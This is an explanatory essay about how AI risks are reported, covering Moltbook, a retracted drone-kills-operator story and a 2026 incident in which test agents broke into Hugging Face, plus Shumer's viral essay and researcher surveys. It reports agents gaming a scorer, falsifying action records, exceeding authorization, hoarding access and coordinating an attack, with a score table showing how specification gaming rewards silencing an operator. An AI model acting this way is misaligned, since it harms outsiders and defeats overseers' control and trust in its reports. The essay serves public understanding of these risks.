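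Li's data suggest that the agents had few conversations through which such influence could spread. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on one of the first's posts only about 1% of the time. This is evidence against the idea of a society of agents making plans together. But a hidden command can work on an agent that reads it once and never replies, so the lack of conversation gives little protection against an attack.

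A few accounts could also dominate what the agents read. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, and posted almost all of theirs on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Whoever ran the accounts used automated scripts, and could have spread malicious instructions the same way.

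In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether the agents' posts have real causes and effects, leaving aside what the agents feel. Any damage would be the same whether an agent was "really" plotting or only playing a role, as in the example of the hospital agent that deletes patients' records.

After his investigation, Stewart still took the risk from AI agents seriously. He told The Verge, in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that "AI scheming is a real thing that we should care about". Less than six months later, agents coordinated an attack and broke into Hugging Face. People who had concluded from Moltbook that stories about cooperating agents are always fake were wrong.

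Secret languages could become a real problem too. Batra told Kahn that companies may train future agents mainly by reinforcement learning, perhaps continuously while they work with other agents. Such agents might well develop shorthand that people could not read, as his chatbots seem to have done, even without trying to hide anything. This would weaken one of the main safeguards that sceptics of AGI risk rely on, because people cannot monitor messages they do not understand. Facebook's researchers had good reason to correct the drift because they wanted a chatbot that could talk to people, but a company whose agents worked faster in shorthand would be tempted to let them keep using it.

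## A drone test that never happened and a break-in that did

Most of the alarming posts on Moltbook existed, but the US Air Force test that news outlets reported in 2023, in which an AI drone killed its operator, never took place. Three years later, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. This story was true, though anyone who remembered the drone story had some reason to doubt it.

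### The colonel's drone

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat at its headquarters in London. In *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, their report for the Society, Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) wrote that one speaker, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, had described "one simulated test" of an AI drone.

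In the passage Willison (2023) quotes, the drone's mission was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human made the final decision on each strike. The drone had learned in training that destroying the missiles was the preferred result, so it treated the human's refusals as interference and attacked the operator. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying next that his team had trained the system to lose points for killing the operator, and that it had responded by destroying the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

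The story spread about a week after the conference. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*, the Air Force denied on Thursday evening that the test had happened, and on Friday the Society announced that Hamilton had retracted his comments. He admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because he considered the outcome plausible anyway.

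The Western Journal's *Air Force Colonel Denies AI Drone Killed Pilot* reports that an Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, also said the colonel's comments "were taken out of context". This is a poor explanation, because Hamilton had described training a system and what it did in response. His own explanation, that he misspoke, fits better. The Air Force's denial is credible because it matches his retraction. Gizmodo raised the possibility of a cover-up but admitted it had no evidence of one.

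Journalists who reported the test as real were repeating a professional society's published account of a senior officer's talk, so the original mistake was not theirs. They did add the comparison to the Terminator films, which appears in the headlines of The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* and Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue*. Nobody died even in Hamilton's first version, because the operator was part of a simulation, but a reader could easily miss this. Vice's *AI controlled drone goes rogue, kills human operator in USAF simulated test* now opens with the retraction, but its web address still contains the original claim.

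### How a score can reward the wrong thing

Hamilton's thought experiment is still a good illustration of specification gaming. Suppose programmers give the drone one point for each target it destroys, and the operator vetoes four of the ten targets. A drone that obeys scores 6, while one that removes the operator can destroy all ten and score 10.

If the programmers subtracted 5 points for harming the operator, attacking the operator would score only 5, and obeying would be the better choice. But a drone that silenced the operator's radio would harm nobody, receive no veto and still score 10.

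The penalty also works only while the operator vetoes fewer than five targets. If the operator vetoes six, obeying scores 4 and attacking the operator scores 5.

| What the drone does | Score with four vetoes | Score with six vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 6 | 4 |
| Attacks the operator, with no penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks the operator, with a penalty of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Silences the radio | 10 | 10 |

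The programmers could instead award points only for strikes the operator has approved, so that silencing the radio would earn nothing. A drone that could mislead the operator about the targets might then get approval for all ten. The programmers want a drone that respects the operator's judgement, but that is hard to measure with a score.

These numbers show which behaviour the score rewards, but a drone would still have to discover that behaviour, whether by chance during training or by planning. It could not learn to attack an operator from a simulation that had no operator to attack. Hamilton called the outcome plausible, but a thought experiment can't show how likely it is.

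Specification gaming is also called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game about a decade ago. It kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program and had to exploit a particular weakness in it to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had turned off the safeguards that stop its public products from hacking, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an internal research model, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which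 was already public.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that its agents rarely gave up. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Others answered, and the agents came to use the place as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had approved.

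The best account of the board is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But METR looked at 533 agents that were already active on the board, and over 90% quickly joined the attack. Difficult tasks seem to have led agents to the board, since 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

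The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to agents taking the same test, and advised that there was no need to stop it.

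### What the agents were trying to do

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and METR read that reasoning in about 1,300 records. This reasoning is better evidence than a chatbot's answers to questions about its feelings, because investigators can compare it with what the agent did next, but it may still leave out part of what caused the behaviour.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct hidden text for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting that text, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and OpenAI points out that none of this improved the agents' scores.

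The drone with a penalty is a close parallel. The agents expected to lose credit for cheating, so they disguised it instead of stopping.

OpenAI emphasises that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though METR says the two were often hard to tell apart. Both explanations describe specification gaming, since the agents were trying to get a passing score and had stopped trying to do the task as intended.

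The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Some refused to take part, and one agent persuaded another not to email a dataset's owner to ask for access. METR found that such concerns rarely changed the agents' behavior. At most six considered reporting the attack to a human, and none tried to.

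Some agents falsified the records of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 records, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might help the group later. In the argument for AGI risk, these are typical instrumental goals. Self-preservation, which is another and is Skynet's motive in the Terminator films, was often missing. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, and some ended their runs early so that others could learn about the scorer.

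The numbers are more reliable than the account of motives. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details before publication. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had also taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators.

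### "Skynet Day"

News reports soon referred to science fiction films. An Associated Press article carried by WTOP News, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), opened by saying that James Cameron had warned us. It compared the break-in to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* learning to open doors and to HAL deciding to kill the astronauts in *2001*. Further down, it said that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

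"Skynet Day", 22 July, was the day after OpenAI's announcement and nine days after the attack had ended. The behaviour had developed over about two months while OpenAI missed or misjudged the signs, but the name suggests a sudden awakening like the one in *Terminator 2*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave readers a better idea of how such an incident happens.

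The Irish Times' *OpenAI agent's startling cyberhack* (2026) used the comparison more carefully. It conceded that this was not Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, but warned that more agents would break out. At the other extreme, ModernityNews' *SKYNET* announced that OpenAI's models had "gone fully rogue". The article then explained that this was a test with reduced safeguards and a narrow goal, but readers who stopped at the headline would have pictured a machine turning on humanity.

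Some coverage made the agents sound too innocent. In late July, Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. This was partly a reasonable reading of early statements that the agents had shown no malice. But an agent can act without malice and still know what it is doing, and METR's report a month later showed that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task. Fortune's later article, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), said that OpenAI had limited METR to a particular period.

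John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, dismissed the film version for a different reason. In Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, he said that OpenAI had been promoting its technology as dangerous since 2019, when it withheld the full version of its model GPT-2. He thinks this implies that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments. OpenAI does gain from looking powerful, so there is good reason to be wary of words like "unprecedented" in its announcements.

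That does not make the break-in a publicity stunt. Hugging Face had reported it five days before OpenAI said anything, and OpenAI admitted in its August report that staff saw warning signs and let the test continue. The Hindustan Times article also claimed that the software was finding weaknesses "as it is supposed to", but the agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in one target program, and Hugging Face was not the target.

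### Reassurances that the break-in contradicts

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to work together or attack Hugging Face, and their instructions ruled out the methods they used. This contradicts the claim, which people often make, that AI does only what someone tells it to do. OpenAI is still responsible for what happened, because it chose the test, built the models and turned off the safeguards.

During ExploitGym, a test meant to measure hacking ability, AI agents broke into a real company outside the test. The incident showed that unintended behaviour by AI agents can harm outsiders. It is also evidence against another reassurance, that misaligned behaviour appeared only in toy environments or in tests that researchers had designed to provoke it. It is still debatable whether collecting access for a higher score counts as "power-seeking".

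The incident gives somewhat more support to the belief that someone can always switch an AI system off. OpenAI did stop the agents, shutting down the research model's known workloads by 23 July and one remaining version on 29 July. But it had to notice the problem first, and the investigation that exposed the agents began on 19 July. By then they had had internet access again since 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face was over.

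The break-in both strengthens and weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for ordinary engineering safeguards. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running during this test. If so, monitoring can work. But one of the richest AI companies had not used it on agents it was testing for their ability to hack, which makes it harder to assume that companies will apply the safeguards they have.

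Identity checks were one barrier that did hold. Bengio and colleagues took some comfort from models' failure to pass them, and the agents similarly seem never to have opened their own Hugging Face account; they used other people's.

### What the break-in does not show

The break-in does not show that AGI has arrived. Hacking is one skill, and the agents showed poor judgement while using it. They spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, got in each other's way and made confident predictions that were wrong. These failures do not prove that AGI is far away either, and the agents did serious damage without being AGI.

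The break-in does not show that AI will cause human extinction. Hugging Face lost some private data and had to repair its systems, but people regained control within weeks, whereas in Carlsmith's version of the argument they lose power permanently. The incident supports the early steps of the argument, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend and finds that more access would help. It provides little evidence for the later steps, in which a system far better than people at planning successfully resists correction.

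There is also no sign that the agents hated people or had become conscious. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning when it found the message board, but this is no better evidence of feelings than LaMDA's supposed fear of death.

The break-in does not show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce its models' tendency to attack computer systems during the test more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own measurement, and even a low rate could matter when companies run very many agents. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

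## What self-described AI experts tell the public

The drone story and the Moltbook screenshots reached most people through news outlets, but someone with a large following can reach the public directly. On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted a roughly 5,000-word essay on X titled "Something Big Is Happening". *Fortune* ran a shorter version the next day as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026).

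By that evening the essay had more than 60 million views on X, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. A week later the columnist Parmy Olson put the figure above 80 million in *The AI panic ignores something important* (2026). X counts these views itself, and QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) warns that the counts are not always reliable. A view also doesn't mean that someone read all 5,000 words. But if one view in fifty came from someone who finished the essay, people read the whole thing more than a million times.

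### The essay and its evidence

Shumer is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite. He told readers he had spent six years building an AI start-up and investing in the field, and was writing for the people in his life who had not.

He began by asking readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were stockpiling toilet paper because of a virus overseas and everyone else thought they were odd. He believed AI was at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid". The comparison is persuasive because readers know how 2020 turned out. But people remember the warning that came true and forget the many that didn't, so the same comparison could be used to support almost any alarming forecast. The early warnings about Covid deserved attention because people could check the evidence for themselves, such as case counts that kept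 doubling.

Shumer's main evidence was his own work. He described telling an AI system what app he wanted, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to tens of thousands of lines of code. By his account, the AI had also opened the app, clicked its buttons and fixed the problems it found, and the result was "usually perfect" when he tested it. He argued that AI companies had focused on coding first because AI that writes code can help build better AI, and that lawyers, accountants, doctors and writers would have the same experience within one to five years.

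He supported this with METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, OpenAI's statement that a new model had helped create itself, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

The essay is mostly about jobs, but the longer version, which a blog reposted with cuts as *Something big is happening* (2026), has a short passage on larger dangers. There Shumer gives a reasonable short list of misalignment and misuse risks: AI that its creators cannot predict or control, AI that makes biological weapons easier to build, and AI that helps governments run permanent surveillance states. He adds, correctly, that Anthropic had seen its own models attempt deception and blackmail in controlled tests. *Fortune*'s version omits the passage, so its readers could easily have concluded that unemployment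 was the only danger worth mentioning.

### What the critics said

AI researcher Gary Marcus called Matt Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he objected that Shumer gave no data to show that AI could write whole complex apps without errors. He also criticized Shumer for not mentioning that METR's benchmark covers only coding tasks and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Marcus added that Shumer had ignored another METR study, in which some programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

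Marcus contrasted Shumer's experience with that of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Anthropic's coding tool sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English sounds she had permission to use and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong.

He conceded that people could now leave the newest systems to work alone for longer. A programmer friend told him that the essay matched his own experience, but that this made the tools more dangerous, because people stop checking work that usually looks right. This also matters for AGI risk, since many proposals for controlling AI depend on people continuing to check its work.

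In *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, *Fortune*'s AI editor (Kahn, 2026) identified the weakest step in Shumer's argument by explaining that coding has automatic tests that other work lacks. Very bad code won't run, and developers can write tests that catch many other faults. AI companies can use those tests as the score in reinforcement learning and improve a coding model with little human help. Nobody has an equivalent test for a legal strategy or a treatment plan.

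Another of Kahn's arguments is weaker. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, models had already matched human experts in many fields. Kahn replied that the experts agreed with each other about quality only 71% of the time, and that the automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He inferred that an automatic check could be wrong in a third of cases. But disagreement isn't the same as error, and the grader agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other. The figures show that professional work is hard to judge, even for people.

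Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier objected mainly to the tone of Shumer's essay. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026), they called it irresponsible and said it should have celebrated a tool that lets anyone build software. They also saw a contradiction between Shumer's claim that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future and his account of making apps from instructions that anybody could type.

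Millions of people can use a model without having any say in how a company trains it or which safeguards the company switches off. The people whose data Hugging Face stored had no say in OpenAI's test.

Chilson and Frazier also exaggerated what Shumer recommended. They accused him of wanting people to become "preppers rather than creators", but most of his advice was to use AI for an hour a day and try to build things with it. He also advised saving money and being careful about new debt. Their case against the opening was stronger, because its comparison with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people.

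### An earlier claim, and Shumer's replies

In 2024, before he wrote the essay *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer announced an AI model called Reflection as the world's "top open-source model". Wikipedia's article on the essay quotes Dan Milmo and Aisha Down of the *Guardian*, who wrote that Reflection was not. Fast Company Middle East also reports that his claims about the benchmark performance of a model he was involved with turned out to be untrue. This is a good reason to wait for independent tests when he praises a model, though it doesn't make his essay false.

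He answered his critics in several interviews, saying he had not meant to scare anyone. He told CNBC that his core message was that workers should start experimenting with AI. He had wanted to write something that would reach his father, a lawyer a few years from retirement. Briefly quotes him as saying that even a 20% chance of such disruption would mean that "people deserve to know and have time to prepare".

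The argument about a 20% chance is sound, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. But in the essay he had written that people in his industry were "not making predictions" and were describing what had already happened to them. A reader who believed that might abandon a law degree, whereas one who accepted a 20% chance might only save some money and try a chatbot.

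Shumer also confirmed that AI had helped him write the essay. According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M view AI essay* (2026), he gave Anthropic's Claude years of essays about AI, told it what he agreed and disagreed with, and talked through his ideas for an hour. After hours of revision, he wrote a draft himself and took it back to Claude for criticism and wording. Marcus had passed on a friend's joke asking why Shumer hadn't let AI write the piece, which wrongly assumed that he had written it without AI. The summary treats the essay's reach as proof that the method works. That reach is evidence that AI can help someone write persuasively, but an inaccurate essay can spread just as far.

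### Four claims, eight months later

Shumer's claim about finished software remains overstated. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Firms may hold back a release for reasons unrelated to the code, but if finished apps simply appeared, as they did for Shumer, releases should have grown much more.

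His use of METR's trend has held up better. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* summarises his forecast as AI that could work independently for days within a year, weeks within two and months within three. METR's figure, the time horizon, is slightly different because it measures how long a skilled person would need for a task, regardless of how long the model takes.

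In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, the equivalent of at least two working days. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Later measurements suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, 16 hours would become 128 hours in a year, or more than three working weeks, so Shumer's forecast is on course, at least for software.

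Marcus's objection about reliability still applies. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that by March 2026 the horizon at a 50% success rate was between a month and several years for software tasks with easily checked results, but much lower at a 90% success rate. Shumer and Marcus could therefore both be right about the same model, since Shumer was impressed by what it sometimes managed and Marcus wanted to know what it could do reliably.

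The claim that "AI is now building the next AI" was premature. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the model as "instrumental in creating itself", and Shumer quoted OpenAI's explanation. Staff had used early versions to debug the training, manage the deployment and diagnose test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because other software companies were using AI for similar tasks.

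Shumer saw where things were heading but described it as though it had already happened. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February, the month of Shumer's essay, and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and benefits from looking advanced, so the 26% needs independent confirmation. The February figure is easier to believe because Anthropic had little incentive to make it so low.

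It is too early to judge the prediction about jobs, because most of the one to five years are still to come. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers, but they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits Shumer's worry about beginners better than his claim that nothing done on a computer is safe. Companies can buy capable models long before they reorganise jobs around them. McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but that the share of firms reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%.

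Shumer wrote only a few lines about AI that its creators cannot predict or control, and those lines have held up best. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether Shumer is a self-described expert

Kahn called Shumer an "AI Influencer", while *Fortune* had introduced him a day earlier as a chief executive. Neither title shows whether he understood the subject he was discussing, since someone can be an expert on one subject and only a self-described expert on another.

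Shumer has spent years building products on other companies' models. He can competently describe what coding tools do for him, though few people have a job like his. He has no comparable record in employment, law or medicine, where he made his largest predictions. *Fortune*'s note on his career lists companies in AI, virtual reality and sporting goods. Discussing how companies train advanced models, he admitted that most people in his position were "building on top of foundations we didn't lay".

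The label therefore fits his forecasts about other people's jobs but not his account of his own. The same test applies to people with better credentials. Amodei's company builds some of the best models in the world, so he learns early what they can do, but running it gives him no special knowledge of how quickly law firms change.

### Misinformation on Instagram and TikTok

Shumer is only one author. To study posts about AI more broadly, researchers at the University of São Paulo analysed 5,000 posts on Instagram and TikTok. Mendes (2026) describes the results for the university's newspaper in *Four out of every ten social media posts contain misinformation*. Despite the broad headline, the researchers looked only at posts about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

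The researchers automatically collected the posts, which date from 2022 to 2025, using hashtags such as "#artificialintelligence", "#technology" and "#chatgpt". Because there were so many posts, they used generative AI to classify them by depth, reliability, safety and applicability, then checked results by hand. Luiz Joaquim Nunes, who led the work with Victor de Sales Alexandre, said that such tools compare texts well.

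The researchers found misinformation in four of every ten posts. Of every 30 posts, 16 dealt with how to use AI, only four with its risks, and two with both. Someone who learned about AI from these posts would see many tips and few warnings, though people who have read about killer robots might expect the opposite.

Searching by hashtag finds posts by people who wanted strangers to see them, and misses posts without the tags. It also counts a video with ten views the same as one with ten million, so the four-in-ten figure may not hold for the posts that people watched. Not all the posters were self-described experts, and some were presumably ordinary users showing off a trick.

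Classification errors could matter even more. Suppose that 1,500 of the 5,000 posts, or 30%, contain misinformation, and that a classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 15% of the accurate posts. It would flag 1,425 posts correctly and 525 wrongly. The total of 1,950 is 39% of all posts, which is close to the published figure but above the true share of 30%. How much manual checks can correct this depends on how many posts people reread and how often they disagreed with the AI. Mendes gives neither number and does not explain what counted as misinformation.

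### When a correction goes out of date

The São Paulo researchers listed mathematical operations among the things generative AI cannot do, and cited posts recommending it for calculations as an example of the problem. Their warning was good advice in 2022, when, as Shumer recalls in a passage quoted by Kelly Education, AI could not do basic arithmetic reliably and would confidently answer that 7 × 8 = 54.

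The claim was no longer true when the university published its article in April 2026. AI had achieved gold-medal results on olympiad problems in 2025, and the evidence has grown since. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

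The researchers also made a more careful claim, that generative AI is far from the ideal tool for calculations. This is easier to defend, because a calculator is cheaper and doesn't guess. But it doesn't mean that AI can't do calculations, and a post that recommends AI over a calculator isn't misinformation for that reason alone.

The effect on the figure of four in ten, which represents about 2,000 posts, is uncertain. If the researchers flagged 200 of those posts only for recommending AI for mathematics, and the advice was sound when people posted it, the figure would fall to 36%. If they also accepted recent posts claiming that AI cannot do mathematics, flagging those would raise it again. The percentage is best treated as the share of posts that conflicted with the researchers' view of AI, part of which was out of date.

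It would be fairer to judge each post against the models available on the day it appeared. Recommending ChatGPT for arithmetic was wrong in December 2022, but the same advice about the best models of late 2025 may have been right.

Outdated corrections persist because they look like careful thinking. A person who repeats that AI can't do arithmetic sounds less gullible than one who says it can. Teachers and videos pass the claim on without saying when it was true, long after the models have changed. This can give people false comfort about AGI risk, since someone who believes AI fails at simple sums has little reason to worry about what it might do with a computer network. Someone who learns that this correction is wrong may also stop trusting corrections that are still right, such as that a chatbot's talk of fear is poor evidence of feelings.

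Shumer made a similar point about people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave up on it. He was right that they could no longer learn much about current models from that experience. But he also said that anyone who still thought progress was stalling was out of date, had not used the current models or had an incentive to play them down. That went too far, because it dismissed the critics without answering them.

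### What people gain from a claim

Shumer had several reasons to want readers to take AI seriously, including that his company sells an AI product and he invests in the field. He told readers to pay $20 a month for a leading chatbot, follow him on X to find out which model was best, and share his essay. Paulo Carvao wrote in *Forbes* that the essay reads at times like a sales pitch. But Shumer recommended Claude and ChatGPT rather than his own product, HyperWrite, so his most direct potential gain was an audience.

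On 5 February, five days before the essay, he had published *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* (2026) under the line "Full Autonomy Has Arrived". Fast Company Middle East wrote that the essay would have made a far better case if it had been "70% less over the top". But a more restrained essay might have had far fewer readers, because audiences reward strong statements.

Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, argued on CNN's *Inside Politics* (2026) that founders who own shares in AI companies gain when people believe the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. He also complained that warnings about AI rarely explain what the danger is or how to prevent it. That criticism is fair for much of Shumer's essay, but less fair for the passage that *Fortune* cut. Galloway was himself promoting a campaign for people to cancel subscriptions, including to ChatGPT.

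Teaching is another source of income. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* came from someone who teaches executives and students how to use AI, and it called a $20 subscription the best professional development available. Someone in that job gains if readers feel that they are falling behind. But the article also told readers not to wait for a class, which is unexpected advice from someone who sells classes, and it disputed Shumer's most dramatic predictions.

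Critics of AI hype have interests too. Marcus is a well-known sceptic with a newsletter, and sceptical readers reward him for sharing their view. Chilson and Frazier work with the Abundance Institute and used their article to promote laws limiting restrictions on the use of AI. Kahn had written a book predicting that AI would transform office work by 2029, so his criticism of Shumer went somewhat against his own interest and deserves a little more weight.

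A speaker's interest in a claim being believed is a reason to check the claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Otherwise, readers would have to reject everything Amodei says about AI risk because he sells AI, and everything Marcus says against AI because he profits from skepticism about it.

### Checking a claim without relying on titles

Checking a claim usually starts with finding the original statement. A reader who saw "Codex built itself" could have found OpenAI's announcement in a minute and learned that employees had used the model for debugging and similar tasks. If the claim includes a number, it helps to ask what the number measures. "AI can do five-hour tasks" means that AI succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

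Dates matter more for AI than for most subjects. Readers who see "AI can't do mathematics" or "the best model in the world" should ask which model and which month the claim refers to. A claim about a new model deserves more trust once people who don't work with its developer have tested it. Shumer announced Reflection before that had happened.

Predictions are harder to check, but some are specific enough to be proven wrong. "Half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years" gives a quantity and a deadline, although people would still have to agree on which jobs count. No event could disprove a claim like "the future is already here," because it includes no quantity or deadline.

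Readers can also test some claims themselves. They can give a chatbot ten multiplication problems and check the answers on a calculator. A lawyer can give it a contract she knows well, without the client's details, and see what it misses. Shumer's advice to spend time with the tools is useful even for people who reject his forecasts. A few good answers are enough to disprove a claim that a chatbot can't do a task, though not to show how often it fails. Readers can't test the claim that AI could cause human extinction in this way, so they have to rely more on the arguments and on what researchers as a group believe.

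## What AI researchers say about extinction and how it is reported

In 2026, readers could find opposite answers about whether AI researchers expect a catastrophe. In April, a small website published Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). By September, newspapers were quoting researchers who put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Both claims rest on real evidence, but about different questions.

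### The question behind the 3%

The 3% comes from a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words.

One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team reduced these to 51 and then assigned every answer by hand to up to three of them. They placed 3.4% of answers, from about 126 people, under "existential risk", which they defined as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

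| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The last five categories overlap in meaning. For example, one person worried about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. This is close to the final steps of Carlsmith's argument, but the team counted it under disempowerment. The five shares add up to 12%. Because one answer could be in several categories, between 4% and 12% of people gave an answer in at least one of the five. That is a small minority, though it could be larger than the 10.6% for malicious use.

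No single worry dominated. Extinction accounted for 3% of researchers, jobs for 7% and bias for less than 5%, but these low figures don't show that the rest are unworried about those risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues accurately wrote that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. Karanam, who had done most of the coding, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", but her text correctly explained that the 3% were those who were *most* worried about extinction. The Intelligibberish headline implied that everyone else was not worried about it at all.

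Intelligibberish also described the respondents as "the people actually building the systems", but 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the team had also invited social scientists who study AI. The answers were nearly two years old when the headline appeared, and the team had published its first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a year earlier.

### Why a main worry differs from a probability

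Suppose a survey asked drivers to name the one thing that worries them most about driving. Many would probably mention other drivers, the cost of fuel or getting lost, and few would mention dying in a crash. It would be wrong to conclude that the rest think a fatal crash is impossible, since most of them wear seat belts.

In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the team did not define AGI. This hints that many researchers take advanced AI seriously, which fits poorly with the team's conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. However, only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable, and 1% of those who did not, named existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

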